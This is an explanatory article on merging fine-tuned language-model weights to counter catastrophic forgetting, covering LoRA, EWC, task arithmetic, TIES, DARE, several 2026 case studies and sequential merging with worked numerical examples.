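# Model merging for continual learning in large language models, and the use of internal representations to decide what to keep

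## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the merging of weights

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Continual learning is the older problem of training one network on new tasks in sequence while it keeps what it learned before. Both are relevant to large language models because developers keep producing specialised copies of the same model, such as one for mathematics and another for code, and would like a single model with all of these abilities. Merging is meant to produce that model without retraining from scratch and without the data used to train the earlier copies. It can also damage the abilities it combines, so researchers look for signals of what to keep in both the weights and the vectors a model computes internally as it processes text.

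### What fine-tuning changes

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by its weight matrices, mixes in information from other tokens, and produces a new vector for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Unlike the weights, the hidden states change with the input. Researchers often average the hidden states of all the tokens in a text to get one vector for the text.

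A base model is trained on a very large general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower data set, such as worked mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the resulting update has as many entries as the model has weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, saw this as a practical obstacle because each new task for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, meant storing another 350 gigabytes.

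Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. For an input vector x the layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx.

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. A constant also scales the product BA. With the example sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank of 8 needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4 per cent of that. Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for each GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only some of the attention matrices at rank 4.

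After training, one can add BA to W₀ and discard the two thin matrices. The LoRA copy is then an ordinary model with slightly different weights and can be merged like any other. A merge should combine the products BA, because summing the B matrices and the A matrices of two copies separately would give (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ that neither copy learned.

A copy fine-tuned on one task or domain, by either route, is an expert in the vocabulary of merging. (The word has another meaning in mixture-of-experts networks, where it refers to a component inside a single model.)

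### Forgetting and its usual remedies

Fine-tuning raises the score on the new task but often lowers scores on older ones. This drop is called catastrophic forgetting, or simply forgetting. The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, when a small network that had learned sums involving the number one failed them after a single round of practice on sums involving two. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that this happens because training on a new task changes weights that older tasks depend on, and nothing in the new data restores them.

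Large models still forget when they are fine-tuned. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that scores on general abilities had fallen by 33.2 percentage points on average. Eight models tuned for coding dropped from 75.0 to 45.1 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Three other models were tuned to estimate the nutritional value of meals from English descriptions. When the description was in another language, they replied in that language only 1.9 per cent of the time, down from 77.3 per cent before tuning.

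These figures measure forgetting as a drop in performance, which can happen because the model has lost knowledge or because its behavior has changed. For example, a model that replies in English to a Spanish question may still know Spanish but have picked up a habit of answering in English from its training data. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tabulates earlier studies that also suggest behavior can change without knowledge being lost. One attributes the losses mainly to weaker instruction-following, and another to a bias in how the model infers which task the prompt calls for.

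Preventing forgetting involves a trade-off between stability, which means keeping performance on old tasks, and plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) named the failure of plasticity intransigence. A model that never changes, for example, forgets nothing but has high intransigence. They measured it as a reference model's accuracy on the newest task minus that of the model trained in sequence. The reference model is trained on all tasks' data together, which is called joint training and is the usual standard of comparison in this field.

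The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into the new training so that the weights have to fit both old and new data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the number of examples to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues limited storage to at most 5 per cent of the earlier data, but even that requires access to the data, which someone who downloads a published model often lacks.

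A second approach penalises changes to the weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, adds a term to the loss L_B that training on task B minimises:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, λ sets how much the old task counts, and Fᵢ estimates how much weight i matters to task A. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, in practice the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities on A's data. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the penalty if its F is 10 and only 0.0125 if its F is 0.1. Penalizing weights unequally is essential. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every weight the same penalty, in a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks with scrambled pixels, the network kept much more of task A than it did with no penalty but could not learn task B properly. With EWC,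 it learned task B and retained task A.

Chaudhry and colleagues point out that the original form of EWC needs a separate set of importance values for every task and an extra pass over each task's data to compute them. For a model with seven billion weights, each task adds seven billion values. Their variant keeps a single running estimate of these values instead.

One can also leave the base model unchanged and give each task its own module. This prevents forgetting because no task overwrites another's weights, but extra layers slow the model down. In Hu and colleagues' tests on a medium-sized GPT-2, answering one short input at a time took 21 to 30 per cent longer with adapter layers. LoRA modules avoid this delay once they are added into the model's weights, but the system must then select the right module for each request, and no single module covers a request that needs two skills. Tang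 and colleagues address this by having the fine-tuned model answer first and giving its answer to the original model as context. The pair kept 92.0 per cent of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2 per cent of the lost general ability, but every query requires running both models.

*CapTrack* (2026) still lists replay, regularisation (EWC-style penalties) and architectural constraints as the classical remedies for forgetting. Replay and penalties have to be applied during training, whereas merging can be applied to experts that have already been trained and published.

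### Adding up task vectors

Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θₜ for those of the expert on task t. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector as the difference between them:

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀.

Plain averaging of n experts gives

θ_merged = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n,

and task arithmetic replaces the factor 1/n with an adjustable scale λ:

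θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ).

Averaging is therefore the special case λ = 1/n. A more general weighted average gives each expert its own share, with shares that add up to one. All of these methods need experts with the same architecture. In practice, the experts also need a common base model, because copies fine-tuned from one base tend to be joined by a straight path of low error through weight space (linear mode connectivity). With a single expert, setting λ below 1 moves it part of the way back towards the base, which *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes as a common way to recover general skills that fine-tuning has weakened.

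Averaging needs no data during merging. Task arithmetic needs no training data from the earlier tasks, but Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing candidate values on held-out examples. On eight image-classification tasks, adding two task vectors kept 98.9 per cent of the experts' accuracy on average, while the best model built from all eight kept 91.2 per cent.

A model with two weights is enough to show where the loss comes from. Let the base be (1.0, 1.0), expert A (1.4, 1.6) and expert B (1.2, 0.5). The task vectors are

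τ_A = (0.4, 0.6) and τ_B = (0.2, −0.5).

Both experts move the first weight in the same direction, and averaging moves it by 0.3, a fair compromise. They move the second weight in opposite directions, so the average change is only 0.05 and the merged model is (1.3, 1.05). The merge has undone nearly all of the large change each expert made to that weight. Raising λ does not help. The two changes to the second weight sum to only 0.1, so restoring A's change of 0.6 would take λ = 6, and the first weight would then move by 3.6, nine times as far as A moved it. This kind of damage to one task, caused by combining its update with another's, is called interference.

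### TIES and DARE

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) traced interference to two sources, the clash of signs in the example and dilution. If A changes a weight by 0.5 and B changes it by a meaningless 0.01, the average is 0.255, so A loses nearly half of a useful change without any benefit to B. TIES addresses both problems in three steps.

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes by absolute size (the top 20 per cent in the standard recipe) and set the rest to zero.
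2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the trimmed changes of all experts and take the sign of the total.
3. Average those that agree: for each weight, take the mean of the non-zero changes that have the elected sign, ignoring the others. Then multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

Trimming removes the 0.01, and the mean skips the resulting zero, so A keeps its full 0.5. In the two-weight model, if both changes survive the trim, the changes to the second weight add up to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The elected sign is therefore positive, only A's change enters the mean, and with λ = 1 the merged model is (1.3, 1.6). The second weight keeps all of A's change and loses B's, so it is 1.6, whereas B had moved it to 0.5. When changes conflict in sign, TIES keeps those in the direction with the larger total size, without testing which task needs the weight more.

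TIES can trim so heavily because most of the changes made in fine-tuning matter little. Across eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues found that experts that kept only the largest 20 per cent of their changes performed about as well as the full ones. On T5-large, a 2019 language model, the separate experts averaged 88.8 and joint training scored 88.1. With the scale tuned on validation data, TIES reached 76.9, ahead of task arithmetic at 73.3 but well below both. With fixed settings that need no validation data, TIES was slightly ahead of task arithmetic on T5-large but behind it on the smaller T5-base, 69.7 to 73.2.

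DARE, short for drop and rescale, comes from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, at random and regardless of size, and divides the survivors by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, nine changes in ten disappear and the tenth becomes ten times larger. The expected value of a change δ stays where it was,

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ,

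and since a layer's output is a sum over many weights, the errors should largely average out. The procedure uses no data, and any merging rule can follow it.

DARE helps merging because large changes from different experts rarely remain on the same weight. At a drop rate of p = 0.9, two given changes both survive only 1 per cent of the time. The expected merged weight is still the same as without DARE (1.05 for the second weight in the example), but individual draws vary widely around it. The variance of each rescaled change is δ²p/(1 − p), or 9δ² at p = 0.9, so the method relies on changes being small and numerous. In ordinary fine-tuned models, where changes mostly stay within 0.002, Yu and colleagues could drop 90 and sometimes 99 per cent of them with little loss. After continued pre-training on large amounts of new text, changes reached about 0.03 and DARE no longer worked. This limits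 its use in continual learning, where a model may drift further from its base with every update.

Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE date from 2022 to 2024, and newer methods mostly modify them or are compared with them. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) count all three among the techniques that made merging mainstream in language-model development.

### Measuring what is lost

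Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting on a task as the best score the model had on it at any earlier stage minus its score now. Merging studies often use a different reference point, the expert. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, define merging loss as

(merged model's score / expert's score − 1) × 100%.

The formula gives a negative number when the merged model is worse, though people usually quote the loss without the minus sign.

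Suppose an expert scores 80 on its task. The merged model scores 62 on that task just after the expert joins, then 70, 66 and 56 after three further merges. Forgetting is 70 − 56 = 14 points, and merging loss is 56/80 − 1 = −30 per cent. If the merged model had scored 56 throughout, forgetting would be zero but merging loss would still be −30 per cent. A method can therefore show almost no forgetting because it never absorbed the expert's ability, so forgetting scores should be reported with the merging loss, or at least the raw accuracy.

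By this measure, the 98.9 and 91.2 per cent reported by Ilharco and colleagues correspond to average losses of 1.1 and 8.8 per cent. Cao and colleagues found much larger losses when they merged eight experts at a time on GLUE, a set of short language-understanding tests.

| Base model | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 17.3 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 57.0 |
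| Llama 3.1, 8B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 31.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 13.7 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 17.4 | 17.0 | 26.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 19.0 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 31.9 |

*Average merging loss in per cent, from Cao and colleagues.*

The spread around most of these averages is 15 to 28 points, so the small differences between columns mean little. DARE's deficit is too large and too consistent to dismiss, and part of it comes from complete failures. Qwen2.5-7B merged with DARE scored zero on two of the eight tests. TIES was designed to improve on averaging but does no better on most of these models. The task mattered more than the method. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the 7B expert scored 88.0, and the merged model scored 63.2 with all four methods.

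## What merging can add without retraining

The heavy losses on GLUE came from merging eight experts at once. Many merges involve only two models, and often one is an earlier version of the other. What such a merge can achieve depends on whether it is meant to restore an ability that fine-tuning damaged, combine abilities that separate experts already have, or create an ability that none of them had.

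The best evidence is for using merging to restore abilities that fine-tuning damaged. The weights from before fine-tuning still contain the intact ability, so the merge only has to bring enough of it back. Combining experts works well for pairs but less well as the number of experts grows, as Ilharco and colleagues showed in their image experiments.

There is little evidence that merging creates new abilities, and most of it turns out to show merging combining abilities the parent models already had. Crisostomi, for example, uses merging to transfer mathematical skill from one language to another, and one of the tests is a set of grade-school problems in Japanese. A merged model that beats both parents on those problems does something useful that neither parent did, but its mathematics came from training one parent and its Japanese from training the other.

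Merged weights are a weighted sum of existing weights, so the only new information comes from the choice of coefficients. Choosing one value out of eleven adds at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Every ability in a merged model must therefore come from training done before or after the merge.

### Why averaged weights can still work

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both compute the same function, because the neurons in a layer can be in any order. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Its input weights are 1 and −1. A second network with input weights −1 and 1 computes the same function, but averaging the two gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the output is zero for every x.

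Crisostomi developed an algorithm for merging networks trained from different random starting points, which first reorders the neurons so that they correspond. Copies fine-tuned from one base inherit the same order and can skip this step. The case for merging them rests on the premises that the copies stay in one connected region of low loss, that their updates roughly add, and that updates for different tasks interfere little.

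The connectivity premise concerns the straight line between two sets of weights,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

The loss barrier on this line is the largest amount by which the loss at θ(α) exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B)].

If two models have losses of 0.4 and 0.6 and the midpoint between them has a loss of 0.52, the midpoint is only 0.02 above their average. A midpoint loss of 2.0 would mean a barrier of at least 1.5. Two models are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero.

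*Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest recent evidence from language models. It tested merges at steps of 0.1 between two descendants of Llama 3.1 8B. Medical accuracy rose towards the middle of the line between them and fell again towards the far end. These are test scores, not losses, but a high loss barrier would have made accuracy collapse in the middle.

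A common ancestor does not guarantee this. *ORBIT* (Verma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to recommend products, then interpolated its weights with those of the original model. No ratio kept both the new skill and the old ones at a useful level. Wortsman and colleagues had earlier reduced forgetting with this kind of interpolation, so the failure probably reflects how far this fine-tuning had moved the model.

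The premise that updates add has a neat justification for short training. Crisostomi shows that, under standard assumptions, task vectors approximate gradients, the directions in which the loss changes fastest. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two tasks' losses at the base weights, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One full step on each task alone gives

τ_A = −ηg_A and τ_B = −ηg_B.

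One gradient step on the sum of the two losses changes the weights by −η(g_A + g_B), which is exactly τ_A + τ_B, so after one step adding task vectors is the same as joint training. After two steps the results differ by about η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A), where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the two losses. They differ because each expert computes its second step from weights that don't include the other's first step.

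An example with a single weight shows how the gap grows. Suppose the weight starts at 0, two tasks both have the loss ½(w − 1)², and η is 0.1. After one step, each expert is at 0.1, so their updates sum to 0.2, which matches joint training. After two steps, the sum is 0.38 and joint training is at 0.36. When training has finished, the experts and the jointly trained model are all at 1, but the experts' updates sum to 2. Scaling the sum by λ = 0.5 corrects this only because both tasks' losses are lowest at the same weight.

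This is one reason an expert's skill at its own task poorly predicts how well it will merge. It also suggests that lightly trained experts should merge better. That inference doesn't apply to merging a model with its own starting point, because there is no second update to add.

The third premise, low interference, concerns what one task's update does to another task's inputs. If x is an input to a layer from task A, the merged layer computes

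(W + τ_A + τ_B)x = (W + τ_A)x + τ_B x,

and the last term is the interference. With a single row τ_B = (0, 0.5), the input (2, 0) gives no interference and the input (2, 1) gives 0.5. The same update can thus be harmless or harmful depending on the hidden states that reach it, which weights alone do not reveal.

The main reason to expect little interference is that an expert can lose most of its changes with little harm, which TIES and DARE rely on. But Crisostomi finds that each layer's update is concentrated in a few directions, so two tasks can interfere in those directions even when their largest changes are to different weights. Merges of many experts sometimes fail completely for similar reasons.

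### Thomson

The largest documented use of merging to restore damaged abilities is at Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) adapted two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, to legal, tax and news work. Both had already been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Continued pre-training, which trains a model to predict the next token of new documents, is known to damage those abilities in particular.

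The team first changed how each model answers politically contested questions, which produced versions called Snowdon. They then continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens, split about equally between proprietary documents, synthetic text derived from them, and general material for replay. Next they merged the result with the model from just before this training:

θ_merged = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after.

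Post-training followed, first on pairs of better and worse answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The merge step uses no data, but the full pipeline uses a lot, since a third of the pre-training mixture was replay.

To choose the settings, Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the amount of text from 20 to 200 billion tokens. They merged the resulting models at ratios from 1:9 to 10:0 and gave each merged model the same amount of post-training. In their account of merging, they don't give a single final ratio and say only that the successful ratios were conservative, meaning that the merged models kept a smaller share of the newly trained weights.

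The alternatives to merging (LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter schedules) all reduced forgetting, but weakened learning of the new domain by a similar amount. After post-training, none of the resulting models beat a model that had skipped continued pre-training, either on the target domain or on general ability. Merged models beat it on both, provided the continued training had been strong enough.

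Chen and colleagues measure training strength as the learning rate multiplied by the number of tokens, which varied a hundredfold across their grid. The best compromises came from strong training followed by a conservative merge. This is the most surprising result in the report, because if strong training moves a weight by 0.010, a merge with α = 0.3 leaves a change of 0.003, which a gentle run could have produced directly. Since the changes are the same size, the advantage presumably lies in their direction. Longer training would find a better direction, and the merge would then set how far to follow it. The experiments do not test this explanation.

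The final scores reflect every stage, so they are less informative about merging. Including Snowdon in the comparison at least separates what happened before the merge from what came after.

| Category | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
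| General reasoning | 66.6 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |

*Scores in per cent for the large models, from Chen and colleagues. The overall average covers further categories and leaves out adversarial testing.*

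Thomson scored 5.5 points higher overall than its Qwen base. About half of that gain came from long context and political neutrality, where most of the improvement had already appeared by the Snowdon stage. The legal and tax gains came later, from an unknown mix of continued pre-training, the merge and post-training.

Chen and colleagues' table shows lower scores in coding, factuality, mathematics, robustness and adversarial testing, although they report mild forgetting only in coding. Three of the four points lost in coding were already missing from Snowdon before any continued pre-training, so merging with Snowdon could not restore them. A merge with the original Qwen might have done better, while also bringing back some of the political behavior the team had removed.

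The drop in robustness deserves more attention. The category has two parts. The first tests whether a model notices that a legal question lacks essential facts, and Thomson improved on Qwen there, from 52.7 to 57.9. The second tests whether the model refuses a user's request to build an argument on an overruled precedent. If the category score is the plain average of the two, the score on the second fell from about 81 to 63, which is a substantial loss for a model meant for lawyers.

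The smaller model showed a similar pattern. Its overall average rose from 71.7 to 74.6, while coding fell from 39.8 to 37.4 and multilingual ability from 73.1 to 71.9. Unlike in the larger model, robustness rose, from 48.7 to 56.3.

### Two medical merges

Lyu and colleagues' design is closer to combining two models' abilities, although they present the work as a remedy for forgetting. They trained a clinical model, GatorTronLlama, by continuing to pre-train the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 282 billion tokens of medical papers, guidelines and hospital notes. The base model had never been instruction-tuned, so the clinical model had little instruction-following to forget. They merged it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

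They compared linear interpolation with spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which follows an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors,

θ_merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω] θ_B.

For the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the linear midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, while the SLERP midpoint is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. The difference shrinks quickly as the angle between the vectors narrows. At 10 degrees, SLERP multiplies each vector by 0.502 at the midpoint, compared with 0.5 for linear interpolation.

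| Model | Medical average | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTronLlama | 68.96 | 22.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.45 | 52.53 |
| SLERP, t = 0.4 | 70.39 | not given in figures |
| SLERP, t = 0.7 | 69.69 | 51.66 |

*Scores in per cent, from Lyu and colleagues; t is the share given to the instruct model.*

At t = 0.7, the merged model reached 98.3 per cent of the instruct model's score on IFEval and did slightly better than both parents on medicine. That is a good result for 40 minutes of computation. However, the merge at t = 0.4 had the best medical score, and no merged model matched the instruct model at following instructions.

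The medical gain is also small, at 1.43 points over the better parent, and the team picked the best of a grid of merges on the same tests that they report. More strikingly, the parent trained on 282 billion tokens of clinical text scored only half a point higher than the general model on these benchmarks.

The evidence for the merge is stronger after further fine-tuning. The team trained each model on five clinical writing tasks, such as summarising a hospital stay, and scored the outputs by their overlap with reference texts. The SLERP merge scored highest on all five. On X-ray reports it did as well with 64 training examples (0.517) as the clinical model did with 256 (0.516). The linear merge, which weighted its source models equally, scored below the unmerged clinical model on two tasks. The two merges used different ratios, so these results do not show that interpolating along an arc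 caused SLERP's advantage.

Lyu and colleagues describe testing the models again for instruction-following after this second round of fine-tuning but report no scores. It is therefore unclear whether the ability the merge added survives the next update, which matters for continual learning.

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) come closer to actual restoration in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They continued pre-training three instruction-tuned models for two passes over 7.3 million German medical web documents, then used SLERP to merge each resulting model with its original instruction-tuned version.

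| Starting model | Before | After continued pre-training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

*Average accuracy in per cent on four German medical tests, from Doll and colleagues.*

Nearly all of the new knowledge in the two smaller models came from training. Merging added between 0.1 and 1.4 points, less than one standard error in each case. Scores on some individual tests fell, and Mistral-7B lost more than four points on anatomy. The result is still mildly encouraging, since mixing the old weights back in could easily have weakened what the models had just learned.

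Results on longer answers were more mixed. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the merged Qwen model won 66 per cent of comparisons with the model it started from. Against the much larger Mistral-Small-24B it won 31 per cent, up from 9 per cent before adaptation. The merged 24B model lost to its starting model, although it had scored higher on the medical tests. Doll and colleagues suspect the cause was the merge settings, which they had not tuned for a model of that size.

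The worst failure was in Mistral-7B, which mixed languages in 12 of 216 answers before adaptation and in 207 after training and merging. This did not show in the multiple-choice scores. The Qwen model did not have this problem and made fewer typing errors than before, while both 7B models became wordier.

Doll and colleagues conclude that merging restored instruction-following. Their head-to-head comparisons exclude the models that received continued pre-training without merging, because those models had lost too much of their instruction-following ability to be compared. The comparisons therefore show that the merged models were usable, but not how much of the lost ability they recovered.

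### When one merge at the end is too late

Verma and colleagues' recommendation model is a harder case, because the new task looks nothing like ordinary text. Each product has an identifier made of four special tokens, and the model learns to predict the identifier of the next product a customer will review. Fine-tuning on the sports goods data cut the model's average over eight language and reasoning tests from 35.7 to 15.5, roughly chance level. With the toys data, nearly all of the drop came in the first 2,000 of 50,000 steps.

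Their remedy, ORBIT, merges during training instead of after it. After every step it measures how far the model has moved from its starting weights θ_init. If the distance exceeds a limit ε, it replaces the current weights with the average

θ ← (θ + θ_init)/2,

and training continues from there. The preferred distance is the share of weights whose sign differs from the original, with a limit of 0.7 or 0.75 per cent. Checking it requires no data and no gradients, only the original signs. The averaging does need the original weights, but no examples from earlier tasks.

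One averaging step does not always restore a weight's original sign. If a weight began at 0.02 and is now −0.05, one merge takes it to −0.015 and a second to +0.0025. In general, the number of merges needed is the smallest k for which 2ᵏ is greater than 1 plus the ratio of the weight's current size to its original size. Here that ratio is 2.5, so k is 2. Repeated merges will therefore eventually bring the distance under the limit, though in the experiments one merge was always enough.

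| Data set | Text score: start, fine-tuned, ORBIT | Recall at 10: fine-tuned, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| Sports, 1B model | 35.7, 15.5, 29.0 | 3.76, 2.58 |
| Toys, 1B model | 35.7, 15.6, 31.0 | 6.57, 4.40 |
| Beauty, 1B model | 35.7, 15.7, 30.5 | 6.06, 3.90 |
| Sports, 4B model | 57.0, 15.6, 47.9 | 3.63, 2.58 |

*Scores in per cent from Verma and colleagues, using the better ORBIT limit for each 1B data set. Recall at 10 is how often the right product is among the model's first ten suggestions.*

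ORBIT recovered 66 to 78 per cent of the lost text performance and kept 64 to 71 per cent of the recommendation performance. The ordinary fine-tuned model kept all of its recommendation performance but essentially none of its text performance. ORBIT therefore offers a much better compromise, although it loses some of both.

The evidence for using distance to trigger merges is weaker than the evidence for merging repeatedly. Soup-to-Go, an earlier method that averages with the starting weights at fixed intervals, did nearly as well as ORBIT on the 4B model, with a text score of 48.1 and recall of 2.54. ORBIT's advantage was clearer on the 1B model. ORBIT's merges were close together at first and settled to about one every 3,000 steps, which suits a task where most of the damage happens early.

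Differences in training also complicate the comparison with a single final merge. The ordinary fine-tuned model used a peak learning rate of 0.02, whereas ORBIT and Soup-to-Go used a constant 0.001 in the main comparison and trained for up to four times as many steps. A rate twenty times lower could by itself keep a model closer to its starting point. A fair test would apply one final merge to a model trained at the lower rate, but Verma and colleagues do not report one.

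### What merging saves and what it still needs

To treat all tasks alike, joint training has to start again whenever a task arrives. With ten tasks of equal size, retraining on everything so far takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of training, while training ten experts once each takes 10. Merging also lets organisations contribute experts without pooling their data, and the user runs a single model afterwards. However, merging can reduce quality, and on T5-large, TIES performed well below joint training.

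A single merge can take much less time than training. Lyu and colleagues made nine merged models in 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Instruction-tuning their clinical model took 18 hours and 20 minutes on the same hardware and used 409,593 labelled examples. The 40 minutes exclude evaluating the nine models, and neither time includes the clinical pre-training or Meta's work on the instruct model.

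Merging can be a small part of the total cost of developing a model, as it was for Thomson. Chen and colleagues report that continued pre-training used 54 per cent of the large model's computation and post-training used nearly all of the rest. They put the cost of the final run at under 450,000 US dollars, and that of the whole development effort, including staff and reusable infrastructure, at about 40 million. The merge made the expensive training usable but did not replace any of it.

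Merging also requires models with a common architecture and a common base, so one cannot average a Gemma with a Llama, or a 7B model with a 24B one. Weights that training adds to the architecture have no counterpart in the older model, so Verma and colleagues had to leave the weights for their new product tokens out of every merge.

Merging also requires choosing a coefficient. Producing a model with each candidate value takes almost no compute, but evaluating it can take a lot. Chen and colleagues compared candidates after post-training, so each one required another training run. A value that suits one model may not suit another, and the test scores used to choose it can miss a serious fault, as they did with the language mixing in Mistral-7B.

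Finally, the merged model often needs more training before it can be used. Thomson went through two further stages, and Doll and colleagues recommend targeted instruction tuning to address the faults their merges left. Each additional stage can cause further forgetting, and the problem grows when new models keep arriving and each merge becomes the starting point for the next.

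## Merging new models one after another

To merge five experts at once, a developer needs all five at hand, and when a sixth arrives the developer needs the first five again. Sequential merging instead folds each new model into the current merged model, after which the developer can delete it. If Mₖ is the merged model after k models and θₖ is the newest one, each step computes

Mₖ = merge(Mₖ₋₁, θₖ, θ₀), starting from M₁ = θ₁.

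*Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main advantage of sequential merging is that it needs less memory. Twenty experts with seven billion weights each, plus their base, take up 294 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A sequential merge holds at most three models at once, or 42 gigabytes. However, the order in which models arrive can affect the result, because each step changes the input to the next. This can happen with TIES, because the sign it elects depends on what the merged model already contains, but not with task arithmetic, which adds λτₖ at each step and reaches the same sum in any order.

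### Two designs

Papers on sequential merging use the same terms for two procedures. With independent experts, developers fine-tune every model from the base model, and only the merging is sequential. With chained training, they fine-tune each new model from the current merged model, so the training is sequential too. Independent experts can come from anyone who has published a model, whereas chained training requires control over every training run.

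The simplest merging rule treats these two designs very differently. It is

Mₖ = (1 − a)Mₖ₋₁ + aθₖ.

For independent experts with a = 0.5, every merge halves the share of everything already in the model.

| After merge of | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 experts | 50 | 50 | | | |
| 3 experts | 25 | 25 | 50 | | |
| 4 experts | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | |
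| 5 experts | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |

*Share of each expert in the merged model, in per cent.*

If each merge gives the new expert weight a and the existing merged model weight 1 − a, the first expert's share after k models is (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹. With a = 0.5, that share is about 0.0002 per cent after twenty models. A smaller a preserves more of the first expert but leaves the newest with a small share. With a = 0.1, the first of five experts keeps 66 per cent and the fifth gets 10 per cent.

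A running average fixes the imbalance by setting a = 1/k at the kth merge. At the fifth merge, the new expert gets 20 per cent of the model, and the share of each of the four older experts falls from 25 to 20 per cent. *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging* (Lin and Kang, 2026) extends this to tasks of unequal importance. If task k has importance wₖ, the merged model moves a fraction wₖ/(w₁ + … + wₖ) of the way towards the new expert. On a straight path, a first task three times as important as each of four later ones ends with 3/7 of the model, or 43 per cent.

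Weighting all experts equally still shrinks each one's update, to a fifth of its size with five experts and a twentieth with twenty. Tang, Yang and colleagues measured the effect on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In its smallest version, averaging eight experts closed 43 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base model and the experts. Averaging twenty closed 16 per cent, although the larger set also contained different tasks.

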